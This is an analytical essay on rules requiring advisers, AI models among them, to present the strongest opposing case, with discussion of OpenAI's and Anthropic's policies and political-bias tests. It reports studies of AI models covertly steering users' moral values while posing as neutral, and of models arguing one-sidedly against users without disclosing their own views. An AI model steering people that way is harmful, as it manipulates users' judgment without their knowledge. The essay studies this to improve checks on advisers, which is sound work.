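# Choosing the Strongest Counterargument as an Adviser's Own Judgment

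## The rule that an adviser must present the strongest opposing case

A steelman requirement is a rule that an adviser must present the strongest case against a position along with the case for it. The adviser can be any person, institution or system that informs someone who has to form a judgment, such as a doctor, a civil servant, an electoral commission or an AI model. Under the rule, a surgeon who recommends an operation must also give the patient the best reasons for not having it.

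The rule is meant to limit how much an adviser can steer the person who asks. The adviser usually knows more than that person, who sees only the facts and arguments the adviser brings, in the adviser's words and order. An adviser can therefore push someone towards a conclusion without lying. One way is through a framing effect, which occurs when people judge the same facts differently depending on how someone presents them. Patients, for instance, agree to an operation more readily when they hear that 90 in 100 people survive it than when they hear that 10 in 100 die.

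A general instruction to be neutral does little to prevent slanted framing, since advisers often frame a question without noticing. Requiring the opposing case at least lets a reader check whether it is there. It has to be the *strongest* case because, if the rule required only "both sides", an adviser could raise one weak objection, refute it, and leave the person more confident than before.

### Straw men, steelmen and the ideological Turing test

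A straw man is a weakened version of an opponent's view, which a speaker attacks in place of the real one. Suppose a city council is considering a rule that no new building may rise above three storeys, and an adviser who dislikes the rule writes the briefing. "Supporters just don't want newcomers" would be a straw man. (Some supporters may well think it, which makes it a convenient one.)

Steelmanning, the opposite practice, means stating an opposing view in its strongest form, even if no opponent has put it that way. For example, an economist advising the council might decide that the best argument for the height limit is that it holds down land prices, because developers pay less for a plot that can carry only three floors. That could be a better argument than any the supporters have made, but if they want sunlight on their street, none of them may care about it.

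The ideological Turing test sets a different standard. To pass, a person must state a view so well that the people who hold it take the speaker for one of their own. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, proposed it in 2011 to test Paul Krugman's claim that liberal economists could explain what their conservative colleagues thought, but conservatives could not explain what liberals thought. He adapted the format from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a judge question a machine and a human in writing and try to tell which was which. In Caplan's version, the judges are people who hold the view being stated. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join a chat room with five liberals who held doctorates in social science, answer questions from liberal readers for an hour, and let the readers vote on who was the impostor.

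So the economist with the land-price argument has produced a steelman but would probably fail Caplan's test. A ghostwriter who reproduced the supporters' actual reasons, including the weak ones, would pass the test without having steelmanned anything. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters a lot for a rule about advisers, because in steelmanning the adviser judges how good the argument is, while in Caplan's test the adherents judge whether it sounds like theirs. The aim behind both is much older, and people usually cite John Stuart Mill's demand to hear opponents at their best.

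### How AI companies have written the rule

The plainest existing steelman requirement is in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI trains its models to follow this public description of how it wants them to behave. Under the version of 27 October 2025, models discussing a topic with several perspectives should describe the significant views fairly, "present the strongest arguments for each position", and give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it.

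In a nearby passage, OpenAI prohibits the model from ever pursuing its own agenda by steering users. Its list of ways to steer includes "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" and refusing to discuss a controversial topic, along with psychological manipulation and concealing relevant facts. OpenAI therefore accepts that an adviser can influence people merely by choosing what to stress.

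The rule has exceptions. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. It should state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. It should simply answer questions that have no valid opposing perspective, such as whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. These exceptions are sensible, but they require the model to decide whether a question has a second side before it can apply the rule.

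The rule is also only a default. A user can ask for a one-sided argument and get it, and so can a developer who builds a product on OpenAI's models. In one of the document's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so. OpenAI notes that the person chatting with it may not know this. The company is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where it tells the model not to let third parties' customisation introduce biases or omissions that could undermine people's ability to form informed opinions.

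Even where the default applies in full, its two halves are hard to reconcile, because "strongest" refers to the quality of an argument and acceptance to the number of people who hold a position. The passage also doesn't specify whether those people are the user's compatriots, the experts, or everyone alive. A position with few supporters and one excellent argument would have that argument presented, but presumably with little prominence. A popular position with thin evidence could get a lot of prominence or very little, depending on how the model weighs acceptance against evidence.

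One of OpenAI's own model answers gives an idea of how much room this leaves. The question is whether taxes on the wealthy should go up. The approved answer gives supporters an argument from revenue and an argument from fairness, since richer people can afford to contribute more. Opponents get lower investment, slower growth, weaker incentives to innovate and capital flight, all of them economic. The answer leaves out the argument of principle that many opponents would put first, that people have a right to keep what they have earned. Whether that argument is stronger than the one about capital flight is a fair question, and a libertarian and an economist might well answer it differently. Nothing in the reply would alert a reader that anyone had made a choice. (The example is short and probably nobody at OpenAI meant it as the last word on tax policy, but it is there to show the model what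 a good answer looks like.)

OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company argues in its announcement of 29 October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that more capable models need good judgment for situations their instructions do not address. In 2025, the strongest-arguments rule appeared under the heading "Seek the truth together". That was still a main heading in August 2026 but has since been removed, according to a comparison of the August and October texts in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026).

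Much of the guidance under the heading seems to have outlasted the heading itself. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that approaching questions objectively remains one of the firmer defaults. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes the same default and mentions the growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) works through a marked-up comparison of the old and new texts and finds them "philosophically and practically similar". None of these three accounts reports what became of the sentence about the strongest arguments. Given the similarity Mowshowitz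 found, it would be a little surprising if OpenAI had dropped the idea altogether, but the exact wording is certain only for the 2025 version.

In a passage of the 2026 text that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also objects to a model that privately decides what a person really wants, or "what future society should choose", because this replaces people's judgment with its own. The model should instead consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more slowly. It can raise these considerations, but the user makes the decision.

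This is a reasonable line, and it is hard to think of a better one for OpenAI's example of a user about to send an angry email. But the model must still decide which consequences the user has overlooked. OpenAI is wary of making such judgments itself. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it argues that training models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Ranking the arguments on a moral question seems to be the same kind of act, though a much smaller one.

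### Anthropic's instruction and the White House order

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, chose Caplan's standard. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* that Anthropic uses its system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives with every conversation, to tell the model to be able to pass the ideological Turing test when asked to articulate an opposing view. (The rating in the title comes from Anthropic's own automated measure.) Claude should also avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, and use neutral terms.

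Anthropic and OpenAI differ on how much attention a model should give each side. Anthropic's stated aim is to treat competing viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". OpenAI's 2025 rule is to give views attention in proportion to their acceptance and evidence. If four-fifths of the public and most of the research supported one side, a model following Anthropic's aim would write two cases of similar depth, while one following OpenAI's rule would write a long case for that side and a short one for the other. Each company could accuse the other of tilting the answer, because equal depth makes a weak minority view look stronger than it is, and proportionate attention makes it harder for a good minority view to gain support.

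The federal government, a customer of both companies, also has a position on neutrality. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". The order demands ideological neutrality and names diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI. Roytburg writes that AI companies have to navigate these purchasing rules at a time when complaints of bias can become a serious business risk. Anthropic had been training Claude for even-handedness since early 2024, so the order did not create its policy. But the order gives companies a commercial reason to look neutral to the administration, which is a party to many of the disputes in question. A later administration could keep the demand for neutrality but name a different example of ideology, and a company that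 wanted to keep its contracts might then change which arguments it presents as the strongest on some questions.

OpenAI also concedes in both versions of its document that the models people use do not yet fully reflect the rules in it.

### The long reflection

Some philosophers have considered decisions large enough to match OpenAI's worry about a model that decides "what future society should choose", which seems too grand for a conversation about taxes. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposed the long reflection, an idea that William MacAskill has also developed. Humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low level, then take time, perhaps a very long time, to work out what is worth valuing. Only after that would it make irreversible choices, which might include how to divide up the resources of space, whether to create enormous numbers of digital minds, and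 how far to alter human nature.

People who entered such a period with capable AI systems would almost certainly use them as advisers. The literature on even one of these questions is already more than most people could read, and AI systems could add to it faster than anyone could keep up. An AI that simply announced the answer would defeat the point by doing everyone's reflecting for them. The natural remedy seems to be a steelman requirement, under which the AI presents the strongest case for every side and humans weigh them.

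But this is also the setting where biased advice would do the most harm, because an irreversible choice can't be corrected later, whereas a voter who regrets a choice can often vote differently next time. Human advisers lean in different directions, so their errors partly cancel, but a handful of AI models might advise nearly everyone. A slight preference for one sort of counterargument would then appear in billions of conversations at once. In 2025, OpenAI already described its systems as interacting with hundreds of millions of people. The mistake would also be hard to notice. If a surgeon presents an operation too favourably, people can eventually detect it from the death rate, but there is no comparable figure for a civilisation that has persuaded itself to adopt the wrong values.

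Even if AI advisers are entirely honest and follow the steelman requirement exactly, each will present a few arguments and leave out thousands that readers have no practical way to check. Someone has to decide which opposing argument is strongest, and the requirement doesn't specify who.

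## The argument that choosing the strongest counterargument is a form of steering

The relocation argument is the claim that a steelman requirement moves the adviser's influence into the choice of counterargument and does not remove it. It doesn't depend on bad faith, and it has four premises:

1. Most contested claims face more objections than an adviser can present.
2. People disagree about how to rank those objections, so the adviser has to pick a standard.
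3. Which objection the reader meets, and in what form, affects what the reader ends up believing.
4. The reader sees the objection the adviser picked but not the ones it passed over.

If the first three are true, the adviser's own judgment still affects the reader's conclusion. The fourth means the reader is badly placed to notice or correct for this effect.

The premise about ranking has exceptions. If an engineer has found a crack in a bridge, the crack is the best objection to driving a lorry over the bridge by any reasonable standard. The argument applies to questions where no objection is best by every reasonable standard, which probably include most of the moral and political questions people take to an adviser.

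Consider the claim that the welfare of future people counts as much as ours. Philosophers have raised at least four objections to it:

- **Duties to those near us.** People owe more to their own children and neighbours than to strangers, and someone born in the year 3000 is about as much of a stranger as anyone can be.
- **Particular people.** An act is bad only if it is bad for someone in particular. Large choices change who is born, so most people alive in 3000 could not complain that we had made them worse off, because otherwise they would not exist.
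- **Ignorance.** We have almost no idea what our actions will do in a thousand years.
- **Tiny chances.** If future lives count in full, then a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten trillion of them outweighs the certainty of saving a million people today, which seems absurd.

An adviser who asserts the claim under a steelman requirement has to present the strongest of these, and that takes several decisions.

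### The adviser's decisions, in order

The adviser must first decide whom to answer. Some people reject the claim and think that future people count for less. Others accept it but think it has little bearing on what anyone should do. The argument from ignorance doesn't support the first view, since not knowing how to help someone doesn't make that person's welfare less important, but it may be the best argument for the second. Readers seldom say whether they are asking about value or about action, so the adviser has to decide.

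Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) use a formal model in *Choosing the Lens* to prove that this choice alone can decide the outcome. In the model, every argument belongs to a perspective, and an argument can successfully attack another only if its perspective is active and ranks at least as high as the target's. A failed attack counts as a defeat for the attacking argument. Their worked example uses only letters, but it can be illustrated with the software review that opens the paper. In that review, a team wants approval to change a live service, and the reviewers care about performance, reliability or cost. Suppose the team argues that its change will make the service faster. The performance reviewer objects that a simpler change would work better. The reliability reviewer objects to both changes and wants none, and the finance reviewer objects that making no change would cost too much.

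If all three reviewers take part, the team loses however the reviewers are ranked, because only the reliability reviewer's objection can defeat the simpler change, and it also defeats the team's change. But if the team chooses a review track that leaves out the performance reviewer, nobody argues for the simpler change. The team then wins if finance ranks above reliability, because finance defeats reliability. Every argument is still on the record in its original words. Sadowski and Chudziak also prove that finding a winning selection of perspectives is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the number of perspectives grows. That difficulty offers little protection here, because three perspectives allow only eight selections.

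An adviser discussing future people could do the same thing without meaning to. If it looked for objections only among utilitarians, who judge acts by their total effect on welfare, it would find objections about ignorance and tiny chances, but would probably miss those based on people's duties to their own children.

The next decision is which argument to use. An argument's strength is how good it is by a stated standard. At least three standards are reasonable here: how well the argument supports its conclusion, how much it persuades readers, and how important it is to the people who reject the claim or give it little weight. The scores below, out of ten, are invented.

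| Objection | Support for its conclusion | Power to persuade | Importance to adherents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties to those near us | 5 | 6 | **9** | 20 |
| Particular people | **8** | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| Ignorance | 3 | **9** | 4 | 16 |
| Tiny chances | 7 | 7 | 7 | **21** |

The argument about particular people wins on support, because if it is sound then the claim is false. The argument about ignorance is the most persuasive, because everyone has seen a forecast fail. The argument about duties matters most to the people who actually disagree. The argument from tiny chances wins on none of these three standards but has the highest total, so an adviser who adds up the columns would choose it. If the adviser counts the adherents' column twice because the view is theirs, the argument about duties wins by 29 to 28. An adviser could therefore call any of the four arguments the strongest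 without falsifying any scores.

Invented scores prove only that this can happen. There is some evidence that it does happen in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, who had four AI models debate 145 moral and other subjective questions. The models won over the judge more often when they argued for the position they had favoured beforehand. But when another model compared their arguments in pairs, it rated the ones for the position they had *not* favoured as better. Persuasiveness and quality picked different arguments. (Both judges were AI models, so human readers might not show the same split.)

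The adviser also has to choose a version of the argument. A crude version of the argument about particular people implies that burying a bomb set to explode in 200 years wrongs nobody, as long as the burial also changes who is born. A more careful version holds that we must not harm whoever comes to exist, but have no reason to bring more happy people into existence. The careful version is much easier to defend, largely because it includes so much of the claim it is supposed to oppose. People often strengthen an argument by removing whatever looks false, which can remove part of the actual disagreement.

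People disagree about what is false, so a steelman is the strongest version of a view only in the judgment of the person who builds it. This can be a problem when an adviser builds one for somebody else, though not when someone builds one in private to test their own beliefs. The best-known example is in Ozy Brennan's 2016 post *Against Steelmanning*, where a liberal improves a Marxist's argument into a liberal one. The Marxist might object to the private ownership of factories, for instance, and the improved version might object to low wages, which a liberal can fix with tax credits. The liberal may be sincere, and the argument is better by liberal standards, but a reader who wanted to know what can be said for Marxism has been given a liberal argument instead.

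In Noahpinion's *Against steelmanning*, the columnist Noah Smith applies Brennan's point to a commission he turned down. An editor at the *Washington Post* had asked him for a series making the strongest possible case for Donald Trump's economic proposals. Smith writes that a critic is "an unreliable guide to the best version of an idea". He opposes mass deportation, and thinks that an honest attempt to defend it might come out as "this doesn't do much for us, but law and order come first". Or he might argue that deportation would make room for more legal immigration, which supporters of deportation probably don't want.

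In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Rob Bensinger (2022) collects similar complaints from people whose views others have steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that steelman versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that steelmanning usually ends up as "weakmanning" compared with trying to pass the other person's ideological Turing test. These are anecdotes from people who argue for a living, and they don't show how often steelmanning misrepresents someone's views.

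*On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024), a reply to Bensinger, argues that passing the ideological Turing test is the niche skill, not steelmanning. That is plausible for two people trying to find out whether a claim is true, since a good argument is good whoever thought of it. The adviser's reader is in a worse position, because nobody from the other side is there to object that the improved argument isn't theirs. The adviser may even have replaced their argument with a different one for the same conclusion. An Econlib article describes doing this to someone who wants a higher minimum wage, and objects that it treats the person's stated reason as a pretext, as if they would want the increase whatever the argument for it.

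The adviser then has to choose how to word the objection. "People naturally care more about their own" makes the duties objection sound like an admission of selfishness. Most readers would find much the same objection harder to dismiss if it were worded as "A father who lets his daughter drown in order to save two strangers has not understood what a father is."

Emphasis can also steer people. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told a chatbot to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" while shifting people's ratings of an immoral act, on a scale from 1 to 9, in a direction it was not to reveal. With people who had judged the act leniently, the chatbot had to stress considerations such as foreseeable harm and irreversible consequences, raising them as questions and comparisons,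 and it pushed the other way with people who had judged the act harshly. As the title reports, the changes in people's values lasted. The method requires no false statements. Unlike an adviser under a steelman requirement, the chatbot had orders to steer, but the adviser has much the same freedom to decide which considerations to stress.

For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), researchers had a model write a case for and a case against, then combine them into a balanced answer. They regenerated the answer whenever the two sides took up different numbers of lines. This is a sensible control for an experiment, but equal length isn't always equal treatment. Most readers already believe that they owe more to their own children, so one line is enough to remind them. The argument about particular people takes a paragraph to make sense. If each objection gets five lines, the first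 has more space than it needs and the second is barely intelligible. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, length should be proportionate, so the adviser has to decide beforehand how much space each side deserves.

The adviser also has to decide which side to put first and whether to answer the objection. It could state the argument about particular people very well, then point out that the argument would permit us to leave behind a ruined planet, since the people living there would not otherwise have existed. This would leave the reader with the impression that the strongest objection fails. If the adviser adds no rebuttal, the text ends with the objection and its weaknesses go unmentioned. Neither choice is neutral, but the adviser has to make one. In the debates that Carro and colleagues ran, the side that spoke second had a significant advantage when the debaters took turns, because its final argument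 went unanswered.

An adviser who can choose among four objections, two versions of each, two orders and two lengths, and can include or omit a rebuttal, has 64 different replies that all comply with the rule.

### What the label "strongest" does

Calling a counterargument the "strongest" also implies that the omitted ones are weaker, which can leave the reader worse off than if the adviser had raised no objection.

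Suppose a reader thinks the claim about future people has a 50% chance of being true. The reader also thinks there is an 80% chance that a strong objection exists if the claim is false, and a 30% chance if it is true. Among 200 such claims, half of them true, strong objections would exist against 30 of the true ones and 80 of the false ones. If the adviser presents a strong objection, the claim is one of those 110, of which 30 are true, so the reader's confidence in it should drop to about 27%.

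If the adviser instead presents a weak objection as the strongest, a reader who believes the label will infer that no strong objection exists. Of the 90 claims that face no strong objection, 70 are true, so the reader's confidence in the claim rises to about 78%.

Without the label, the same feeble objection would have left the reader near 50%, because someone can raise a feeble objection to anything, so meeting one is hardly evidence either way. The extra 28 points come from the label. Good judgment doesn't protect the reader, because correctly seeing that the objection is feeble is what raises their estimate to 78%. A reader who mistook it for a strong objection would have lowered their estimate.

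A sincere adviser who overlooks the best objection brings the reader to the same 78% as one who hides it, so the result doesn't depend on the adviser's honesty.

The reader can partly protect themselves by distrusting the label. Suppose the reader thinks that when a strong objection exists, the adviser misses or hides it half the time. The adviser would then present a feeble objection to 85 of the true claims and 60 of the false ones, so a reader who met one should raise their confidence in the claim only to about 59%. A reader who distrusts the label completely stays at 50%. But if the adviser was honest and thorough, the distrustful reader has ignored good information and should have gone up to 78%.

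People may not be this careful. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma influenced people's judgments whether or not it came with an argument. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a moral adviser. They conclude that chatbots give developers "considerable power over our moral judgments". Recommending an answer to a dilemma is different from calling an objection the strongest, but if reasons make so little difference, readers probably aren't checking whether the objection deserves that label.

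### Why the choice is hard to see

Readers can check a quotation or a statistic, but to check that an adviser chose the strongest objection, they would have to go through the objections the adviser left out, which is the work they went to an adviser to avoid.

Someone who reads a brief with no opposing case knows there is another side to look for. When the brief includes a steelman, the reader has less reason to look, so the adviser's influence is less visible. The adviser may not notice it either, since someone who finds the ignorance objection more impressive than the others will usually just think it is the better objection.

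In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in six AI models. They first made each model choose a side on 220 contested questions, such as whether a universal basic income should replace means-tested welfare, and treated the choice as the model's own position. In fresh conversations, they then asked for the strongest good-faith argument for one side or the other. All six models argued for either side at close to full strength, and the position they had chosen made almost no difference.

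The model's position affected its replies again when a user mentioned leaning one way and asked for help thinking the question through. When the user leaned against the model's position, 46% of replies criticised the user's view one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user leaned towards it. In 85% of the replies that argued against the user, the model didn't mention having a view of its own.

A neutral-looking answer is weak evidence that a model has no position. Muse Glimmer took a strong position on 73% of the public policy questions when it had to choose, yet it did not state its own view in any of 282 policy replies. Ministral followed the user's lean on policy almost perfectly, but the researchers could still predict from its internal activity which side it would have picked, with 88% accuracy against a baseline of 53%.

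The study gives the relocation argument mixed support. Existing tests of even-handedness typically ask a model to argue a given side, and Pradhan and colleagues found that models can do this very well and still give slanted advice. However, the models left their own positions out when someone assigned them a side, and a steelman requirement assigns a side. But the researchers' AI judges scored only how strongly each reply backed its side, from −4 to +4, so a model that argued a mediocre point forcefully could have scored as well as one that chose the best argument.

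### One choice, repeated millions of times

If a single AI system always presented its top-ranked objection to the claim about future people, millions of readers would learn the argument from tiny chances, and perhaps a reply to it. Few would learn the duties objection, even though it scored 20 to the other's 21. People who hold the duties view would keep meeting opponents who had a reply ready for a different argument.

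In practice the steering would be less extreme, because a model's answers vary from one conversation to the next, users can ask for more objections, and different companies' models behave differently. On public policy, three of the six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested followed the user's lean, one pushed its own view, and two reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. This variety gives some protection to people who use several assistants.

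Pradhan and colleagues still expect each assistant to nudge its regular users towards its own positions, question by question. This is a fairly natural prediction, but they did not test it, since they measured what the models wrote and not what users later believed.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

The relocation argument can support a weak claim, that a steelman requirement does not eliminate the adviser's influence, or a strong claim, that it does not even reduce it. People can easily mistake the weak claim for the strong one, because saying that influence "moves" suggests that the same amount turns up somewhere else.

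The premises support the weak claim. If an adviser has to pick from several defensible objections, and the pick affects what the reader believes, the adviser still has some influence over the reader.

They don't support the strong claim, because none of them compares an adviser bound by the rule with one who is free to ignore it. The third premise, that the choice of objection makes a difference, could be true even if the difference were small. The strong claim would need evidence that an adviser can move readers at least as far by choosing among objections as by leaving them all out.

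In some cases it can. Take the reader who starts at 50%, and suppose that a strong objection exists. Without the rule, the adviser could present it and take the reader to 27%, or keep quiet and leave the reader at 50%, which is a range of 23 points. Under the rule, an adviser whose label the reader trusts could produce either 27% or 78%, which is a range of 51. The requirement has more than doubled the adviser's influence. (This assumes that the reader infers nothing from silence. A reader who expected to hear about any strong objection would also go up when the adviser kept quiet, and the two ranges would be closer.)

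But this result occurs only when the objection is weak and the reader trusts the label. None of the four objections to the claim about future people is weak, so an adviser who picked any of them would give the reader a serious reason to doubt that claim. The strong claim therefore depends on how often advisers pick weak objections and how much readers believe them, and the premises don't establish either.

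## The reply that an imperfect opposing case still limits the adviser

Defenders of the steelman requirement can accept the weak form of the relocation argument and reject the strong one. They reply that an adviser who picks the opposing argument has influence, but so does an adviser under any other rule, including one who says nothing. A doctor who declines to discuss an operation leaves the patient to rely on existing beliefs or on a leaflet from the implant's manufacturer. Since every way of advising involves judgment, the need for judgment is a weak objection to this rule in particular. The rule should be assessed by whether a biased adviser can do less under it than without it.

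The rule seems to do fairly well on that test. It requires an adviser who believes that the welfare of future people counts as much as ours to state at least one of the four objections to that claim well. Without the rule, the adviser could leave out all four or rebut a straw man. Even if the adviser picks the objection that troubles it least, the reader can ask somebody else about it.

But the rule limits an adviser only if someone else can tell when the adviser has broken it, so the reply depends on how well others can check. An adviser that only has to convince itself that it chose the strongest objection can behave much as it would without the rule.

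### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, concede most of the critic's case before answering it. They argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views between left and right are also a political position, and that saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. They add that no one can confirm that an answer is neutral, since its consequences are uncertain and its author's intentions are hidden. AI models also learn from biased text and from the ratings of biased people. Because their output is partly random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer to a particular user.

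Fisher and colleagues draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". If that is right, a developer who can't reach neutrality can still get closer to it. They describe eight ways of doing so, each with a drawback.

| Level | Technique | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users lose information they may need |
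| One answer | Avoidance | The model gives related facts but no direct answer | Saying that schools now get 30% of the budget can sound like approval of 30% |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable viewpoints | Someone has to define "reasonable" |
| One answer | Output transparency | The model labels its answer as biased | A labelled bias can still persuade |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | Answers ignore what a particular user needs |
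| One system | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's leanings | Users hear less from the other side |
| One system | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's biases | The biases can sway even people who know about them |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Many differently biased models compete | Users get contradictory answers |

Reasonable pluralism is the closest of these to a steelman requirement. Fisher and colleagues admit that no answer has room for every view and that equal billing can make a poor view look respectable. They nevertheless chose it as the desired response when they tested models on questions of political opinion. GPT-4o gave several viewpoints on 99.3% of those questions, while DeepSeek's R1 simply took a side on about 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the opposite fault. On questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration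 of Human Rights, where the researchers wanted a plain answer, it gave several viewpoints 69% of the time. (GPT-4o sorted all the answers into types, including its own. When two people checked a sample, the rate of agreement was 75%.)

Raz's point helps a developer only if someone can say which of two answers is closer to neutral, and that takes some kind of test.

### Checking an adviser who keeps the choice

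An adviser can choose the opposing argument and still face checks on how it chooses, such as publishing its criteria in advance. In the invented scores for the four objections to the claim about future people, a different objection ranked first under each standard of strength. If an adviser announces that it will choose by importance to adherents and then presents the argument from ignorance, readers can see that it broke its own rule. The announced standard may still be a bad one. It also has to cover many questions at once, because an adviser that can announce a new standard for each question is as free to choose as if it had announced nothing.

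Another check is to require several counterarguments instead of one. This protects readers from an adviser's mistakes better than from the adviser's bias. If an honest adviser misses the strong objection half the time, three independent picks will all miss it only one time in eight. But an adviser who wants the objections to fail can easily pick three weak ones, and a reader who sees three weak objections may be more reassured than a reader who sees one.

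A simpler option is to choose at random which side goes first, so the adviser can't use the order to steer the reader. This does little for a single patient deciding about an operation, who still sees one side first. But when an AI model answers the same question for millions of people, the effects of order should roughly cancel out across them.

These checks do reduce the adviser's freedom. An adviser with four objections to choose from could write 64 different replies that all complied with the bare rule. Suppose the rule also requires all four objections, fixes their length, bans rebuttals and leaves the order to chance. The adviser can then choose only between the crude and the careful version of each objection, which makes 16 combinations. (Counting replies is a crude way to measure influence, since the version may affect readers more than everything else put together.)

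AI companies have taken the paired test further than any other check. A tester makes matching requests from opposite sides and compares the answers, because a single answer seldom proves much. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and then Islam. It wrote a long list of Christianity's harms, from the cover-up of sexual abuse to colonialism. For Islam, it refused a "blanket attack", offered a critique of particular laws and movements, and stressed that Muslims are diverse. Either answer could pass as reasonable on its own.

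### The companies' own tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a paired test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The tasks range from persuasive essays to funny stories, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the answers. It gives three scores:

- **Even-handedness:** whether both answers are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
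- **Opposing perspectives:** whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for instance with qualifications or counterarguments.
- **Refusals:** how often the model declines the request.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The test conditions weren't quite equal, because the Claude models had a system prompt telling them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini did not. Refusals were rare. Llama 4 had the highest rate at 9%, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1 and 3% for Sonnet 4.5.

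The score for opposing perspectives comes nearest to measuring compliance with a steelman requirement, and it was much lower. Opus 4.1 led with 46%, followed by Sonnet 4.5 with 35% (corrected from the 28% Anthropic first published). Many of the prompts ask for a one-sided essay, so a low score isn't necessarily a failure. The score also measures only whether the other side appears, so an answer can get credit for a single weak sentence.

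Anthropic has kept using the test. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives Opus 4.7 a score of 95% and Sonnet 4.6 a score of 96%, and mentions three outside organisations that are helping to review how Anthropic's models handle free expression and political conversations. In its later system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still uses a Claude model as the grader. It reports a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and a fall in refusals from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the gain came from fairer treatment of requests for humorous political stories and requests to convince the user of something.

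OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles each. The immigration questions, for example, range from a furious one about racist militarisation of the border to a furious one about invasion, with milder ones in between. GPT-5 thinking then grades each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering the sides unevenly, and refusing without good reason.

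Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, whose worst results were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Emotionally charged liberal questions biased the models' answers more than emotionally charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use show signs of political bias, though that percentage includes answers that have nothing to do with politics.

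Asymmetric coverage was one of the three most common faults. It matters most here because OpenAI defines it to include leaving out legitimate perspectives. To detect such omissions, the grader needs a standard for which perspectives are legitimate. OpenAI supplied one through instructions and reference answers it wrote itself, and even those answers didn't get a perfect score of zero.

*Poli-Bias (2026)* extends the two companies' approach to international conflicts, again with a single Claude model as judge.

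The best evidence that such checks can limit an adviser comes from Phan and colleagues, who used one to train a model. They rewarded Qwen3-14B, a small open model, for treating opposing topics alike and for giving real help with both. After about 1,000 training prompts, its score for consistent framing rose from 21% to 62%, and its score on Anthropic's even-handedness test rose from 82% to 98%. This is a before-and-after comparison of one adviser, and no such comparison supports the relocation argument's premises. However, it covers only what the model wrote, and the strong form of the argument is about what readers end up believing.

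### Who checks the grader

Critics can answer that graders have the same problem as the adviser, because to decide whether two essays offer evidence of similar strength, a grader must judge how strong the evidence is. Whoever chooses the grader and writes its instructions also has discretion like the adviser's, and so does whoever chooses a second grader to check the first.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that this is a practical problem. They gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked each whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude judged 48% of the answers non-compliant, and the other two judged about 36% non-compliant each. Each pair of models agreed on between 68% and 77% of the answers. Agreement among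 all three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

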